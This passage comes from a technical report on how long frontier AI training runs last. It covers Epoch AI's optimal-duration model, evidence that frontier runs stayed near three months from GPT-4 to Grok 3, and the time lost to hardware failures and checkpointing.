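Missing the optimum by a few months makes little difference. By the same formula, a run of six or twelve months would reach about 94% of the effective compute of an 8.6-month run that ended on the same day, while a three-month run would reach 67%. In the podcast interview, Sevilla said that a ten-year run would be completely outclassed by one that started in the final year. At 4.05x a year, the one-year run would have about 29,000 times as much effective compute for the same money. Sevilla compared this to the sequencing of the human genome, in which a project that started years later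 with better technology overtook the original one.

Epoch AI also estimated that if durations kept growing at 1.4x a year, training runs for the largest language models would reach the 8.6-month limit in May 2027, with a 90% interval from August 2025 to September 2029. That date implies a trend line at about 4.6 months in mid-2025, but the largest models were taking about three months then. Starting from three months, growth at the same rate would not reach the limit until the second half of 2028.

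Including rising budgets, by contrast, would make the date earlier. Epoch AI left them out of the update because developers can now, with some engineering effort, add new chips during a run. That reason holds if algorithms don't improve, but the May 2026 equation shows that budgets still matter when they do. With the 2025 rates for hardware and algorithms and the 2022 rate for budgets, the equation gives about 6.6 months. Durations on Epoch AI's trend line would have reached that around August 2026, nine months earlier than the published date.

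### A test on 95 training runs

*Empirical Evidence Against "The Longest Training Run"* (2023) tested the 2022 model against records of real training runs. It came out of a mentorship program that paired Epoch AI researchers with students from the Harvard AI Safety Team. The dataset began with 746 runs, but most had no recorded duration, and only 95 were left for most of the tests.

The longest run had taken 4,320 hours, or six months. The paper compared this with four limits, two of them recalculated to assume faster algorithmic progress: 42.6, 9.96, 9.12 and 5.4 months. The run exceeded only the shortest limit. It dates from 2019 and is probably an older, shorter entry for OpenAI Five, whose changing design makes it a poor test of the limits. Without it, even the 5.4-month limit holds for every run in Epoch AI's table up to 2022. This is only weak support for the model, because many other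 explanations would also predict runs of less than five months.

The authors then looked for signs that developers were making the trade-off the model describes. They found very few:

- The average run used a GPU that was 2.54 years out of date, which roughly halved the computing speed per dollar. Larger runs were no better. Among those above 10²⁰ FLOP, the average GPU was three years old.
- Longer runs did not use worse hardware than shorter runs from the same year. The only exception was 2016, for which there were just four runs.
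- Longer runs got much more compute per dollar, which suggests that developers could usually have gained by training for longer.

The third result is less informative than it looks. The authors charged each run the full purchase price of its GPUs, even if it lasted only a few days and the GPUs were then used for other work. This method makes compute per dollar rise with duration almost automatically. The authors also assumed 30% utilization for every run. They left TPU runs out of the cost tests because developers rent TPUs, so there was no purchase price to use.

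The first two results are more damaging. New chips arrive every one to two years, so a developer planning a three-month run will rarely get a better chip by waiting a few weeks. A developer who intends to use older GPUs has even less reason to wait.

AI researchers were also contacted for the study, but many did not reply or could not share details. Most of the answers came from members of EleutherAI, an open research group that has trained several language models. They said hardware and software progress was too hard to predict for them to plan around it. They also claimed, secondhand, that OpenAI had changed hardware partway through training GPT-4 and that this lengthened the run.

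The authors were more than 95% confident that the model does not describe how developers had chosen durations in the past, and 85% confident that this would remain true. But they still thought its limits were plausible, except for the shortest. Their own rough estimate was that runs would stay below about six months until 2030.

These results mostly concern hardware, which now matters less to the limit than algorithms do. In the 2025 update, hardware accounts for about a fifth of the combined rate. If waiting brought no better chips, the optimum would rise from 8.6 months to 10.9. The test did not measure whether developers wait for better algorithms, which would be harder to see in the data.

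### Why developers stop sooner

In a later reply to the study, Sevilla agreed that other considerations affect how long developers train their models. As Sevilla understands it, developers mostly weigh the improvement they see during training against the attention and market share they would lose by releasing later. Sevilla still expected a limit of about a year to hold if hardware and algorithms kept improving as fast as they had in recent years.

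This is a reasonable way to reconcile the model with the test. A developer can stop a run at three months because a competitor is about to release something, without calculating 1/r. The formula then only describes the point at which longer training would stop being worthwhile even if nobody were in a hurry.

Developers also worry about releasing an outdated model. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* notes that runs rarely exceed six months, because the hardware and software behind a longer run could be obsolete by the model's release. The projections in Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030* assume runs of two to nine months. The report describes runs of more than a year as unlikely because developers will want to switch to better algorithms.

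A long run also risks a lot on one design. Sevilla cited an interview in which Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called scaling something of an art and warned against training for a very long time only for the run to go badly wrong. Shorter runs let a developer learn which techniques work at a larger scale before spending more on them.

### How well the assumptions hold

The model's formula also works without a fixed deadline, which matters because AI developers can often move a release date. In *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations* (1999), Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues asked when an astronomer with a fixed budget should buy a computer to finish a given calculation as early as possible. They assumed that computing power per dollar doubled every 18 months. The critical length was again 1/r, in this case 18 ÷ ln 2, or about 26 months, and waiting helps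 only if the calculation would take longer than that on current machines. For a job that would take 41.2 months, the best plan was to wait a year, buy a new computer and run it for 26 months, which would finish about three months earlier than starting at once.

If a job would take less than the critical length, waiting only delays it. A fixed job may describe AI developers' situation better than a fixed deadline does. A developer that wants a model of a certain size, and can train it in three months, should start immediately, although the deadline version would count that run as too short.

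Sevilla and colleagues also defended the deadline by arguing that, when many developers start runs at different times, the most compute-intensive model released in any quarter will come from whichever developer was closest to the optimal length. This argument holds only if the developers have similar budgets. By the 2025 figures, a developer that trains for three months instead of 8.6 can make up the difference with a cluster about 1.5 times as large. The largest developers could therefore keep their lead with runs much shorter than the optimum.

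**Smooth progress.** Both hardware and algorithms improve in jumps. Sevilla and colleagues expected new chip generations to move the optimum by only a few months. Algorithmic progress may be more uneven. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 72% of the efficiency gains it measured at 2023 compute levels, on a logarithmic scale, to the switch to the Transformer from LSTMs, the older design behind Seq2Seq. Most of the rest came from a better balance between model size and the amount of training data.

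If most progress comes from a few breakthroughs, a developer who waits three months will usually gain little but occasionally gain a lot. Developers cannot time a run around a discovery that has not happened yet. Sevilla and colleagues did not model this uncertainty, but they argued that it favors shorter runs, because a developer in the middle of a long one has fewer resources free when something better comes along.

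The limit of under a year assumes that developers can't adopt better algorithms during a run. If they could adopt all of them, better algorithms would no longer be a reason to wait, and the optimal run would last 3.3 years with hardware improving 1.35x a year. In practice, developers can change some things partway through. Many post-training improvements don't need a new pretraining run, although a new architecture usually does. Repeated changes can also make a run much longer, as they did for OpenAI Five.

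A developer who rents chips pays by the hour, so 1,000 chips for 100 days cost about the same as 10,000 chips for 10 days. Since prices fall and algorithms improve, the cheapest plan is to wait until shortly before the deadline and rent as many chips as possible. Sevilla and colleagues acknowledged that their model does not apply in this case, as long as the run needs only a small share of the capacity available for rent.

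The same logic partly applies to developers who own their chips. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* reports that most research and development compute goes to producing data and to internal research rather than to final training runs. A developer with enough other uses for its chips can run experiments while it waits to start training, then use the whole cluster for one short run. Having bought the chips is then no reason to train for longer, so the model's optimal run length is probably too long for such a developer.

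**Unlimited parallel training.** Very short runs on very large clusters eventually stop working, because the chips have to exchange results after each step. Epoch AI estimates that, with current methods, a three-month run cannot efficiently use more than about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP. Beyond that, moving data takes longer than doing the arithmetic. There is also a hard limit at about 2 × 10³¹ FLOP, where the delay in sending each message leaves too little time for all the steps, no matter how many chips the developer adds. For a model with N parameters, this limit is:

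N ≤ (training time × batch size) ÷ (80 × layers × delay per message)

The formula assumes 20 training tokens per parameter, so compute grows with the square of the number of parameters. Doubling the training time doubles the size of the largest possible model and quadruples the compute that can be used to train it. Extending a run from three months to 8.6 months would raise the hard limit about eightfold. Larger batches or fewer layers would also raise it. Llama 3.1 405B used about a five-hundredth of even the lower limit, so neither limit was yet a reason for longer runs when Meta trained it.

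Electricity may become a reason for longer runs sooner. Epoch AI projected that a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 2030 would need about 18 gigawatts if it lasted as long as Llama 3.1's, but about 6 if it lasted three times as long. The lower power requirement encourages developers to train for longer, but it hardly changes the optimum. If electricity were the fixed resource instead of money, the formula would use the growth in computation per watt as its hardware rate, which Epoch AI put at 1.28x a year. With algorithms improving 3x a year, the optimum would then be 8.9 months.

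### What faster algorithmic progress would do

The 3x figure for algorithmic progress has held up fairly well. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gathers several estimates of how quickly the compute or money needed to reach a given performance is falling. Three of them, for image recognition, language-model pretraining and the cost of running models, lie between 2.5x and 3.2x a year. These rates would put the optimal run length between 8.2 and 9.8 months.

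Some estimates are much higher. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined the results of 38 benchmarks into one scale of capability and measured how much less training compute newer models needed to reach the same level. Among the most capable models, the requirement fell about 6x a year. Among the models with the most efficient algorithms, it fell about 9x a year, which would make the optimum:

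1 ÷ (ln 9 + ln 1.35) = 0.40 years, or 4.8 months

The 9x figure is very uncertain. To separate the effect of algorithms from that of compute, Ho and colleagues had to know how much capability rises with compute when the training recipe stays the same. They had enough data on only three model families, all made by Meta. Their estimates ranged from 3x, which would put the optimal run length at 8.6 months, to 40x, which would put it at 3.0 months.

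Progress may also have sped up since then. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, worked for 11 weeks with access to internal data. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, and that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analyzed, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included.

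Doubling the pace of 3x a year means making two years of progress in one, or 9x a year. If METR's estimate applied directly to training algorithms, Anthropic's optimal run length would also be about 4.8 months. With a 1.4x speedup, it would be 6.5 months. But METR measured how quickly models improved at tasks, and some of that improvement probably came from post-training or from better ways of using finished models. Developers can often add such improvements without starting a new pretraining run, so these improvements give them less reason to shorten their runs.

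Tom Davidson's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025) considers a more extreme case, in which AI systems have taken over all AI research and make better AI systems, which then do research faster still. Davidson argues that training runs would get shorter, in answer to the objection that the months needed to train each new generation would hold this process back. By Davidson's central estimate, software would have to double in efficiency about five times before the pace of progress doubled. To keep up, developers would also have to halve the length of their training runs. They could do this by using one more doubling to train an equally capable model with half the compute. Retraining would therefore raise the number of doublings from five to six, and acceleration would take about 20% longer.

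This agrees with the 2022 model, in which doubling the rate of progress also halves the optimal run length. Both require developers to spread the work over enough chips. Davidson noted that retraining could slow progress much more if they could not.

The delay is larger if automation comes suddenly, while runs are still long. In a second set of calculations, Davidson started with algorithms that doubled in efficiency every month, about ten times the current pace, and tracked how long capabilities would take to grow without limit. Real systems would hit a limit first, so only the comparison between cases is useful. In one typical case, the process took 5 months without retraining, 10 months if the first training run lasted 30 days, and 16 months if it lasted 100 days.

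Under the 2022 formula, the optimal run length at that pace would be about 42 days. A developer that expected the speedup would therefore have stopped doing 100-day runs before it began, and the delay from retraining would probably be closer to the 30-day case.

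## Three-month runs at the frontier, 2023 to early 2025

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. Training it took about 68 times as much compute as training GPT-3, and the recorded training time rose from 15 days to 95. Over the next two years, the compute used for the largest run grew another 17-fold, but the recorded training time did not increase.

Epoch AI has identified 33 models, released up to mid-2025, that each took an estimated 10²⁵ FLOP or more to train. Its table of training times covers only six of them, all of which took between 89 and 104 days. That is well under half the recommended 8.6 months, calculated from the 2022 model with 2025 inputs. Training times varied much more among the five smaller models, with between 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ FLOP, that Epoch AI lists for the same period. They ranged from 14 to 180 days, with a median of 30.

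The table below shows the six largest runs and the 180-day one, which produced Falcon-180B, an open language model from the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi. The compute figures and durations come from Epoch AI. No developer appears to have stated how many days its run took. "Reported" means people outside the company published a duration, and "estimated" means someone worked it out from other information.

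| Model | Developer | Published | Training compute (FLOP) | Hardware | Days | Status of the duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | Mar 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 20,000–25,000 A100s | 95 | Reported, from a leak |
| Falcon-180B | Technology Innovation Institute | Sep 2023 | 3.8 × 10²⁴ | up to 4,096 A100s | 180 | Estimated; developer gave rough dates |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | Google DeepMind | Dec 2023 | 5.0 × 10²⁵ | TPU v4s, number unknown | 100 | Estimated |
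| Mistral Large | Mistral AI | Feb 2024 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | probably the Leonardo supercomputer | 104 | Estimated |
| Nemotron-4 340B | NVIDIA | Jun 2024 | 1.8 × 10²⁵ | up to 6,144 H100s | 92 | Estimated; developer gave training speeds |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | Jul 2024 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | up to 16,384 H100s | 89 | Estimated; developer gave GPU-hours |
| Grok 3 | xAI | Feb 2025 | 3.5 × 10²⁶ | about 100,000 H100s | 90 | Estimated |

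### Where the figures come from

**GPT-4.** In July 2023, the newsletter SemiAnalysis published Patel and Wong's *GPT-4 Architecture, Infrastructure, Training Dataset, Costs, Vision, MoE*, but most of the details were available only to paying subscribers. According to a leaked text reposted online as *GPT-4 Tokens*, GPT-4 was trained on about 25,000 A100 GPUs for 90 to 100 days at 32 to 36% utilization. Epoch AI's figure of 95 days is the midpoint of that range.

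The leaked numbers are consistent with each other. At 34% utilization, 25,000 A100s would take 94 days to perform the 2.15 × 10²⁵ FLOP reported in the text. This is weak confirmation, because whoever compiled the text could have calculated one number from the others. The cost estimate implies a slightly longer run of 105 days, since $63 million at $1 per GPU-hour buys 63 million GPU-hours, spread over 25,000 GPUs.

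A year later, Patel and Nishball (2024), in *100,000 H100 Clusters*, gave the same compute and duration but a cluster of about 20,000 A100s. Finishing in 90 to 100 days on that cluster would have required 40 to 44% utilization. Epoch AI still used the range of 90 to 100 days in December 2025, in Lee's *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (2025).

**Gemini 1.0 Ultra.** Epoch AI estimated the model's training compute from partial details of Google's hardware and from the model's benchmark scores. The benchmark method was off by a factor of 2.2 on average when Epoch tested it on models with known compute. A TPU v4 chip has a peak of about 275 trillion FLOP per second, so by Epoch's estimate, a 100-day run at 30 to 50% utilization would have needed between 42,000 and 70,000 chips. Outsiders cannot check the duration without knowing how many chips Google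 used.

Epoch AI estimated the accelerator-hours used to train Mistral Large by dividing the known training cost by the prices of Scaleway, a cloud provider. This does not give the length of the run in days. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, think Mistral probably used Leonardo, a public supercomputer in Italy. If they are right, a commercial rental price may be the wrong basis for the estimate.

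**Nemotron-4 340B.** The *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024) gives the time per training step, so readers can check the run's duration. NVIDIA started with small batches on a quarter of the cluster and doubled the number of GPUs twice. The last row below assumes that NVIDIA kept the final settings for the last trillion tokens, when it switched to higher-quality data.

| Stage | GPUs | Tokens (billions) | Tokens per step (millions) | Seconds per step | Days |
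|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small batches | 1,536 | 200 | 3.1 | 10.3 | 7.6 |
| Medium batches | 3,072 | 200 | 6.3 | 10.3 | 3.8 |
| Full batches | 6,144 | 7,600 | 9.4 | 8.0 | 74.6 |
| Continued training | 6,144 | 1,000 | 9.4 | 8.0 | 9.8 |

The total is 96 days, or 86 without the continued training. Epoch AI's figure of 92 days falls between the two. These totals leave out stoppages. If NVIDIA had lost a tenth of the elapsed time to them, the whole run would have taken about 106 days.

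Llama 3.1 405B, at 68 to 89 days, is the other well-documented run.

### Why Falcon-180B took twice as long

Falcon-180B used less than a fifth of GPT-4's compute but took nearly twice as long to train. According to Epoch AI, a ByteDance language model trained with the company's MegaScale system used almost exactly as much compute as Falcon-180B and took 21 days, so the amount of compute cannot be the reason Falcon-180B took so long.

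The most likely explanation is that the cluster was small for much of the run. Almazrouei, Alobeidli and colleagues (2023) say in *The Falcon Series of Open Language Models* that they trained on "up to" 4,096 A100s rented from Amazon's cloud. They planned from the start to add GPUs during the run, and wrote their software so that training could resume from a checkpoint on a different number of GPUs.

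The paper does not report how long each cluster size was used, but the total GPU time gives a rough idea. KDnuggets (2023) puts it at around 7 million GPU-hours. On 4,096 GPUs throughout, the run would have taken 71 days. Over 180 days, it would have used an average of about 1,600 GPUs, or 40% of the maximum. The 7 million figure is plausible, since it implies GPU utilization of about 48%.

That utilization also suggests that Falcon's cheap network was not the problem. Each GPU had a 50-gigabit-per-second connection, a quarter of what the best A100 clusters offered. Almazrouei and colleagues found that this had only a limited effect on training speed for models up to Falcon-180B's size. They chose the slower network and a lower-memory version of the A100 because they were cheaper and easier to get.

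Starting with small batches explains little of the delay either. The team increased the batch size over the first 100 billion tokens, less than 3% of the run's 3.5 trillion.

The 180-day figure may also be too high. According to the model card on Hugging Face, training started in early 2023, and Almazrouei and colleagues say they finished the whole Falcon series in the first half of that year. A run from January 1 to June 30 would have lasted about 180 days, so the figure is close to the longest these dates allow. A run of four or five months would also fit, and would still be longer than any of the six larger runs.

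### From GPT-4 to Grok 3

Grok 3 used about 17 times as much compute as GPT-4, with a recorded duration five days shorter. The average speeds of the two clusters were:

GPT-4: (2.1 × 10²⁵) ÷ (95 × 86,400 seconds) ≈ 2.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second

Grok 3: (3.5 × 10²⁶) ÷ (90 × 86,400 seconds) ≈ 4.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second

The second cluster was 17.6 times as fast. At GPT-4's average speed, training Grok 3 would have taken more than four years.

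xAI trained Grok 3 on Colossus, a cluster in Memphis, Tennessee. As Fortune (2024) reported, Elon Musk, the company's founder, announced at the start of September 2024 that its first 100,000 H100s had come online after 122 days of work. The table below uses that number of GPUs and the 25,000 A100s from the GPT-4 leak. The utilization figures are the ones needed to make the other numbers agree.

| | GPT-4 | Grok 3 | Increase |
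|---|---|---|---|
| Number of GPUs | 25,000 | 100,000 | 4.0x |
| 16-bit peak per GPU (trillion FLOP per second) | 312 | 989 | 3.2x |
| Implied utilization | 33% | 46% | 1.4x |
| Average cluster speed (FLOP per second) | 2.6 × 10¹⁸ | 4.5 × 10¹⁹ | 17.6x |
| Duration (days) | 95 | 90 | 0.95x |
| Training compute (FLOP) | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 3.5 × 10²⁶ | 16.7x |

More GPUs and faster GPUs contributed by far the most, and about equally. If GPT-4's cluster had only 20,000 GPUs, the number of GPUs grew fivefold and utilization hardly changed.

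The gain in utilization is the least certain part of the table. Patel and Nishball say leading developers reach about 40% on H100s in 16-bit training of very large models. At 40%, 100,000 H100s would have needed 102 days to train Grok 3. xAI may have exceeded 40%, used 8-bit arithmetic for part of the work, or added GPUs before the run ended. Musk planned to double the cluster to 200,000 GPUs within months, and Pilz and colleagues list it at that size by March 2025.

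Two other reports fit a run of about three months. According to R&D World, Grok 3 reportedly took around 200 million GPU-hours, which is 83 days on 100,000 GPUs. Musk said, according to Tom's Hardware, that Grok 3's pretraining took ten times the compute of Grok 2. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 2 took 3.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which would put Grok 3's pretraining at 3.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP, a little below Epoch's figure for Grok 3 in the table.

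Epoch AI's other compute figure for Grok 3 fits a 90-day run less well. Its list of the largest models gives 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, 31% more than the figure in its table of training times. At the same average speed, that much computation would have taken 118 days. To finish in 90 days, the 100,000 GPUs would have needed 60% utilization in 16-bit arithmetic, which is outside the usual range.

### Did durations level off?

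Training compute grew about 4.3x a year between the releases of GPT-4 and Grok 3, in line with the 4–5x a year that Epoch AI found for leading models up to May 2024. If the recorded durations are right, longer runs contributed nothing to that growth.

Durations had been rising until then. Epoch AI estimates that training runs for the largest language models since 2020 have lengthened by 1.4x a year. At that rate, if GPT-4 took 95 days, Grok 3 would have taken about 182. But xAI released Grok 3 only about 170 days after the first 100,000 GPUs came online, and some of that time went to post-training and testing. Unless the run began earlier on other hardware, it cannot have lasted 182 days. For the trend to hold, GPT-4's run would then have to have taken about 47 days, half the leaked figure.

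Slower growth is much harder to rule out. If run length had grown 1.2x a year, the rate for notable models since 2010, Grok 3 would have taken 135 days to train. A run of that length fits between the opening of Colossus and the model's release. It also fits the hardware, since 100,000 H100s at 30 to 50% utilization would have needed 82 to 137 days to perform 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. An error as large as that range in a single estimate could hide two years of growth at 1.2x a year.

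The other four large runs do not settle the matter. The two best-documented, Nemotron-4 340B and Llama 3.1 405B, were released 39 days apart, so they are good evidence that runs took about three months around that time but cannot show a trend. The durations for Gemini 1.0 Ultra and Mistral Large have little public support. Analysts without a figure may also assume a run took about three months because other large runs reportedly did, which would make the durations look more alike than they were.

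Each of the six runs also comes from a different developer, so the data do not show whether any one company's runs got longer. The other 27 models on Epoch AI's list, including GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and all the Claude models, have no recorded duration. The plateau is real only if most of those runs also took about three months, or at least did not get steadily longer.

A lasting plateau would also require a reason for developers to keep stopping at about the same point. Sevilla suggested competition as one reason. In 2023, Patel and Wong argued that developers needed results soon enough to learn from them and change the design, and that money did not limit the largest runs. The need for timely results would limit the number of days a run could take, however large the cluster.

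The need to keep chips free for other work is a less convincing reason. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You of Epoch AI estimates that a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would have used around half of OpenAI's GPUs for three months in 2025. He called this "pretty irresponsible", because the company also needed them for experiments and serving users. But using half of the GPUs for three months takes the same GPU time as using a quarter of them for six. A shortage of chips limits a run's compute, and could even encourage a developer to use fewer chips for longer.

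Finally, clusters would have to grow as fast as training compute. Pilz and colleagues found that the peak speed of the leading company-owned AI supercomputers rose 2.7x a year from 2019 to early 2025. From GPT-4's cluster to Colossus, peak speed rose about 3.7x a year. At 2.7x a year, with the same gain in utilization, Grok 3 would have taken about 168 days instead of 90. The comparison between GPT-4 and Grok 3 therefore depends heavily on one company building an unusually large cluster very quickly.

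Later data centers could train much larger models in three months. Lee calculated in December 2025 that Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta could perform the computation of about 70 GPT-4 training runs in the 90 to 100 days OpenAI took for one. That is about 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, or four times Grok 3's compute.

There is fairly good evidence that training durations stopped growing rapidly, partly from the dates when Colossus opened and Grok 3 came out, but only weak evidence that they stayed flat rather than rising by 10 or 20% a year.

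## Time lost to failures and pauses

Long training runs lose some calendar time to chip failures, restarts, and deliberate pauses. In the best-documented recent runs, failures and slowdowns took up about a tenth of the elapsed time. Meta's OPT-175B, which finished training in early 2022, probably lost nearly half.

### Why one failure stops the whole run

In a synchronous run, all the accelerators work on the same training step. Each one processes part of the batch or holds part of the model, and they then combine their results to update the parameters. None can start the next step until that is done, so the rest have to stop if one fails or wait if one runs slowly.

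Failures also become more frequent as a cluster grows. If each GPU causes an interruption once every M days on average, and the failures are independent, a cluster of N GPUs will have one about every M ÷ N days. Meta's figures for Llama 3.1 imply that M was about 2,100 days. At that rate, a machine with eight GPUs would go almost nine months between interruptions, so a ten-day run like Seq2Seq's would usually finish without one. A cluster of 16,384 GPUs would go about three hours, and one of 100,000 about 30 minutes. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) cites a separate estimate by Erben and colleagues, also of 30 minutes for 100,000 GPUs.

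### Checkpoints, restarts and repeated work

After a failure, software or staff have to notice the problem, find the faulty machine and swap in a spare. They then load the last checkpoint onto every GPU and restart training. The run has to repeat the steps since that checkpoint, on average half the interval between saves.

Saving more often reduces the repeated work, but each save can hold up training too. If a save stalls training for s seconds, the interval between saves is c, and failures come every F seconds on average, then:

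share of time lost ≈ s/c + c/(2F)

The first term is the time lost to saving, and the second is the time lost to repeated work. Their total is smallest when c = √(2sF). If a cluster fails every 3.1 hours and each save stalls training for 30 seconds, the best interval between saves is about 14 minutes, and the run loses 7.3% of its time. If the stall falls to 3 seconds, the best interval is about 4 minutes and the loss is 2.3%. These percentages exclude the time spent finding faults and restarting.

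Developers have therefore worked to shorten the pauses for saving checkpoints. For MAI-Base-1, a language model that Microsoft described in June 2026, the training software first copied the checkpoint from the GPUs to the memory of their host machines. A separate process then wrote it to storage while training continued. According to Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1*, changes to the checkpointing software also made saves more than ten times as fast. Standby machines could take over after a failure. The team also made training exactly reproducible, so it could check that a restart had worked by comparing the repeated steps with the original ones.

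Goodput sums up what all this costs, because it links productive time to elapsed time:

elapsed time = productive time ÷ goodput

A run that needs 90 days of productive training takes 100 days at 90% goodput and 180 days at 50%. A cluster that fails every ten days can lose a day to each failure and still keep goodput at 90%, but one that fails every 30 minutes can lose only three minutes each time.

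### From OPT-175B to Llama 3.1

Meta trained OPT-175B on 992 A100 GPUs. Its paper reports that hardware failures led to at least 35 manual restarts and the replacement of more than 100 machines over about two months. Meta estimated that there were also more than 70 automatic restarts. During a manual restart, engineers paused the run, tested the machines, removed the faulty ones and resumed from the last checkpoint. They also went back to an earlier checkpoint when the model's error began to rise uncontrollably, then continued with a lower learning rate.

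Epoch AI's figure of 33 days for this run is close to the time nonstop training would have taken. At the 147 trillion FLOP per second that Meta reported for each GPU, 992 GPUs would need 34 days to perform 4.3 × 10²³ FLOP. If the run lasted about 60 days, its goodput was around 55%.

Two years later, Meta had automated most of this work. "The Llama 3 Herd of Models" reports 466 interruptions over 54 days of training Llama 3.1, of which 47 were planned, for example to update firmware. The other 419 were unexpected, about one every 3.1 hours, and most came from confirmed or suspected hardware problems. Only three of the 419 needed significant manual work, and more than 90% of the time still went to useful training. The average unexpected interruption therefore took up at most about 19 minutes.

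The 54 days cover only part of the run. By Meta's own figures, 16,384 H100s would have needed 63 days for pretraining without a single stop, even at 43% utilization, the highest Meta reported. The 54 days therefore cannot be the whole of pretraining, as Lablup describes them.

With Llama 3.1's failure rate per GPU and recovery time of 19 minutes, the 100,000-GPU cluster behind Grok 3 would have had about 47 interruptions a day and lost almost 15 hours out of every 24. To finish training in 90 days, its GPUs would have had to run faster than their 16-bit peak during the remaining hours. If the 90-day figure is right and includes stoppages, xAI must have had far fewer interruptions per GPU or recovered from them much faster.

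### MAI-Base-1: 51 lost hours

Microsoft trained MAI-Base-1 on 8,192 GB200 GPUs at one site. Microsoft AI gives a goodput of 90.0% for pretraining and a total overhead of 51 hours, but not the length of the run. The two figures are enough to work it out. If 51 hours were 10% of the elapsed time, then:

elapsed time = 51 ÷ 0.10 = 510 hours, or about 21 days

productive time = 510 − 51 = 459 hours, or about 19 days

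The amount of computation provides a separate check on the run's length. MAI-Base-1 has about a trillion parameters but uses only 34.7 billion of them for each token. By the rule of six, pretraining on 30 trillion tokens took about 6.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. To do that in 459 hours, the GPUs would have needed to average 18.5% of their 16-bit peak, which Microsoft gives as 2.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second per chip. Microsoft reports utilization above 20%, but its figure includes some operations that the rule of six leaves out. The two methods agree well enough to support a run of about three weeks.

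That covers only the main phase of pretraining. The team then trained the model on another 3.55 trillion tokens before starting reinforcement learning. At the same pace, this would have added about two and a half days.

Microsoft also breaks down most of the overhead:

| Cause | Hours | Share of overhead | Share of elapsed time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training ran more slowly than normal | 18 | 35% | 3.5% |
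| No training steps were running | 14 | 27% | 2.7% |
| Repeating steps after a restart | 6.5 | 13% | 1.3% |
| Not itemized | 12.5 | 25% | 2.5% |
| Total | 51 | 100% | 10% |

Microsoft's breakdown lists the 6.5 hours of repeated work as 15% of the overhead, but 6.5 hours is 13% of the 51-hour total. The percentages for the other two categories match that total, so the mistake is probably in the line for repeated work. If 6.5 hours were 15%, the overhead would be about 43 hours and the run would have lasted 18 days instead of 21.

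Microsoft lost more time to slow training than to stopped training. It attributes the slowdown to checkpointing, network problems, memory shortages and changes in hardware health. Counting only the hours when training had stopped would put the loss below 3%. Two developers who count losses differently could therefore report goodputs of 97% and 90% for equally reliable clusters.

Microsoft used eight times as many GPUs as the OPT-175B run but lost a much smaller share of the time. The model's error jumped several times early in training, but it recovered without anyone changing the settings.

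### A smaller cluster in detail

Large companies rarely publish daily records of failures in their training runs. Lablup, whose software manages computing clusters, analyzed a cluster that trained Solar Open, a 102-billion-parameter language model, between August and December 2025. The cluster had 63 machines, including three spares, with 504 B200 GPUs in total.

Over 55 days, the operators recorded 17 failures, or one every 3.2 days. Five involved NVLink, the connection between GPUs in the same machine. Another five were problems, such as poor performance, that produced no matching error code. The table compares the failure rate with those of the two Meta runs. The last column is the number of GPUs times the number of days, divided by the number of events, so a higher figure means fewer events per GPU per day.

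| Run | GPUs | Days covered | Events | Average gap | GPU-days per event |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-175B | 992 | about 60 | over 100 restarts | under 15 hours | under 600 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 16,384 | 54 | 419 unexpected interruptions | 3.1 hours | 2,100 |
| Solar Open | 504 | 55 | 17 failures | 3.2 days | 1,600 |

The definitions differ, so the last column allows only a rough comparison. Still, Llama 3.1 and Solar Open had fairly similar rates per GPU despite a 33-fold difference in cluster size, as expected if failures rise in proportion to the number of chips.

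On the smaller cluster, the median downtime was 3.3 hours when staff restarted training by hand and 1.9 hours when software kept retrying automatically. At those medians, 17 failures would have stopped training for 32 to 56 hours, or about 2 to 4% of the 55 days, plus any time spent repeating work. The same delays would have made Llama 3.1's run almost impossible, since it was interrupted every 3.1 hours.

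Automatic retries often failed as well. Software tried to restart training 73 times across 12 episodes and succeeded in four of the episodes. That 33% success rate was higher than the 12.5% for manual recovery, but the sample is small and the problems may have differed. Retrying does not repair a broken machine, and a few machines caused much of the trouble. Three of the 63 machines accounted for more than half of the times operators left a machine out of a training job.

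Some delays appeared only at full scale. A storage bottleneck occurred on 60 machines but had not shown up in tests on two to four. During Solar Open's development, training took more than eight hours to start because of a data-loading problem.

Slow machines are harder to catch than broken ones because they may produce no error message. On this cluster, operators noticed them only by comparing the speed of different training sessions. Lablup cites two larger studies. Wu and colleagues found that hardware slowdowns affected 59% of jobs using 512 to 1,024 GPUs and delayed them by 35% on average. Lin and colleagues found that slow workers wasted 10.4% of all GPU-hours, mainly because software had divided the work unevenly. Goodput figures can easily omit such delays. If a machine is slow from the first day, its speed looks normal, and the lost time appears as low utilization.

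### Deliberate pauses

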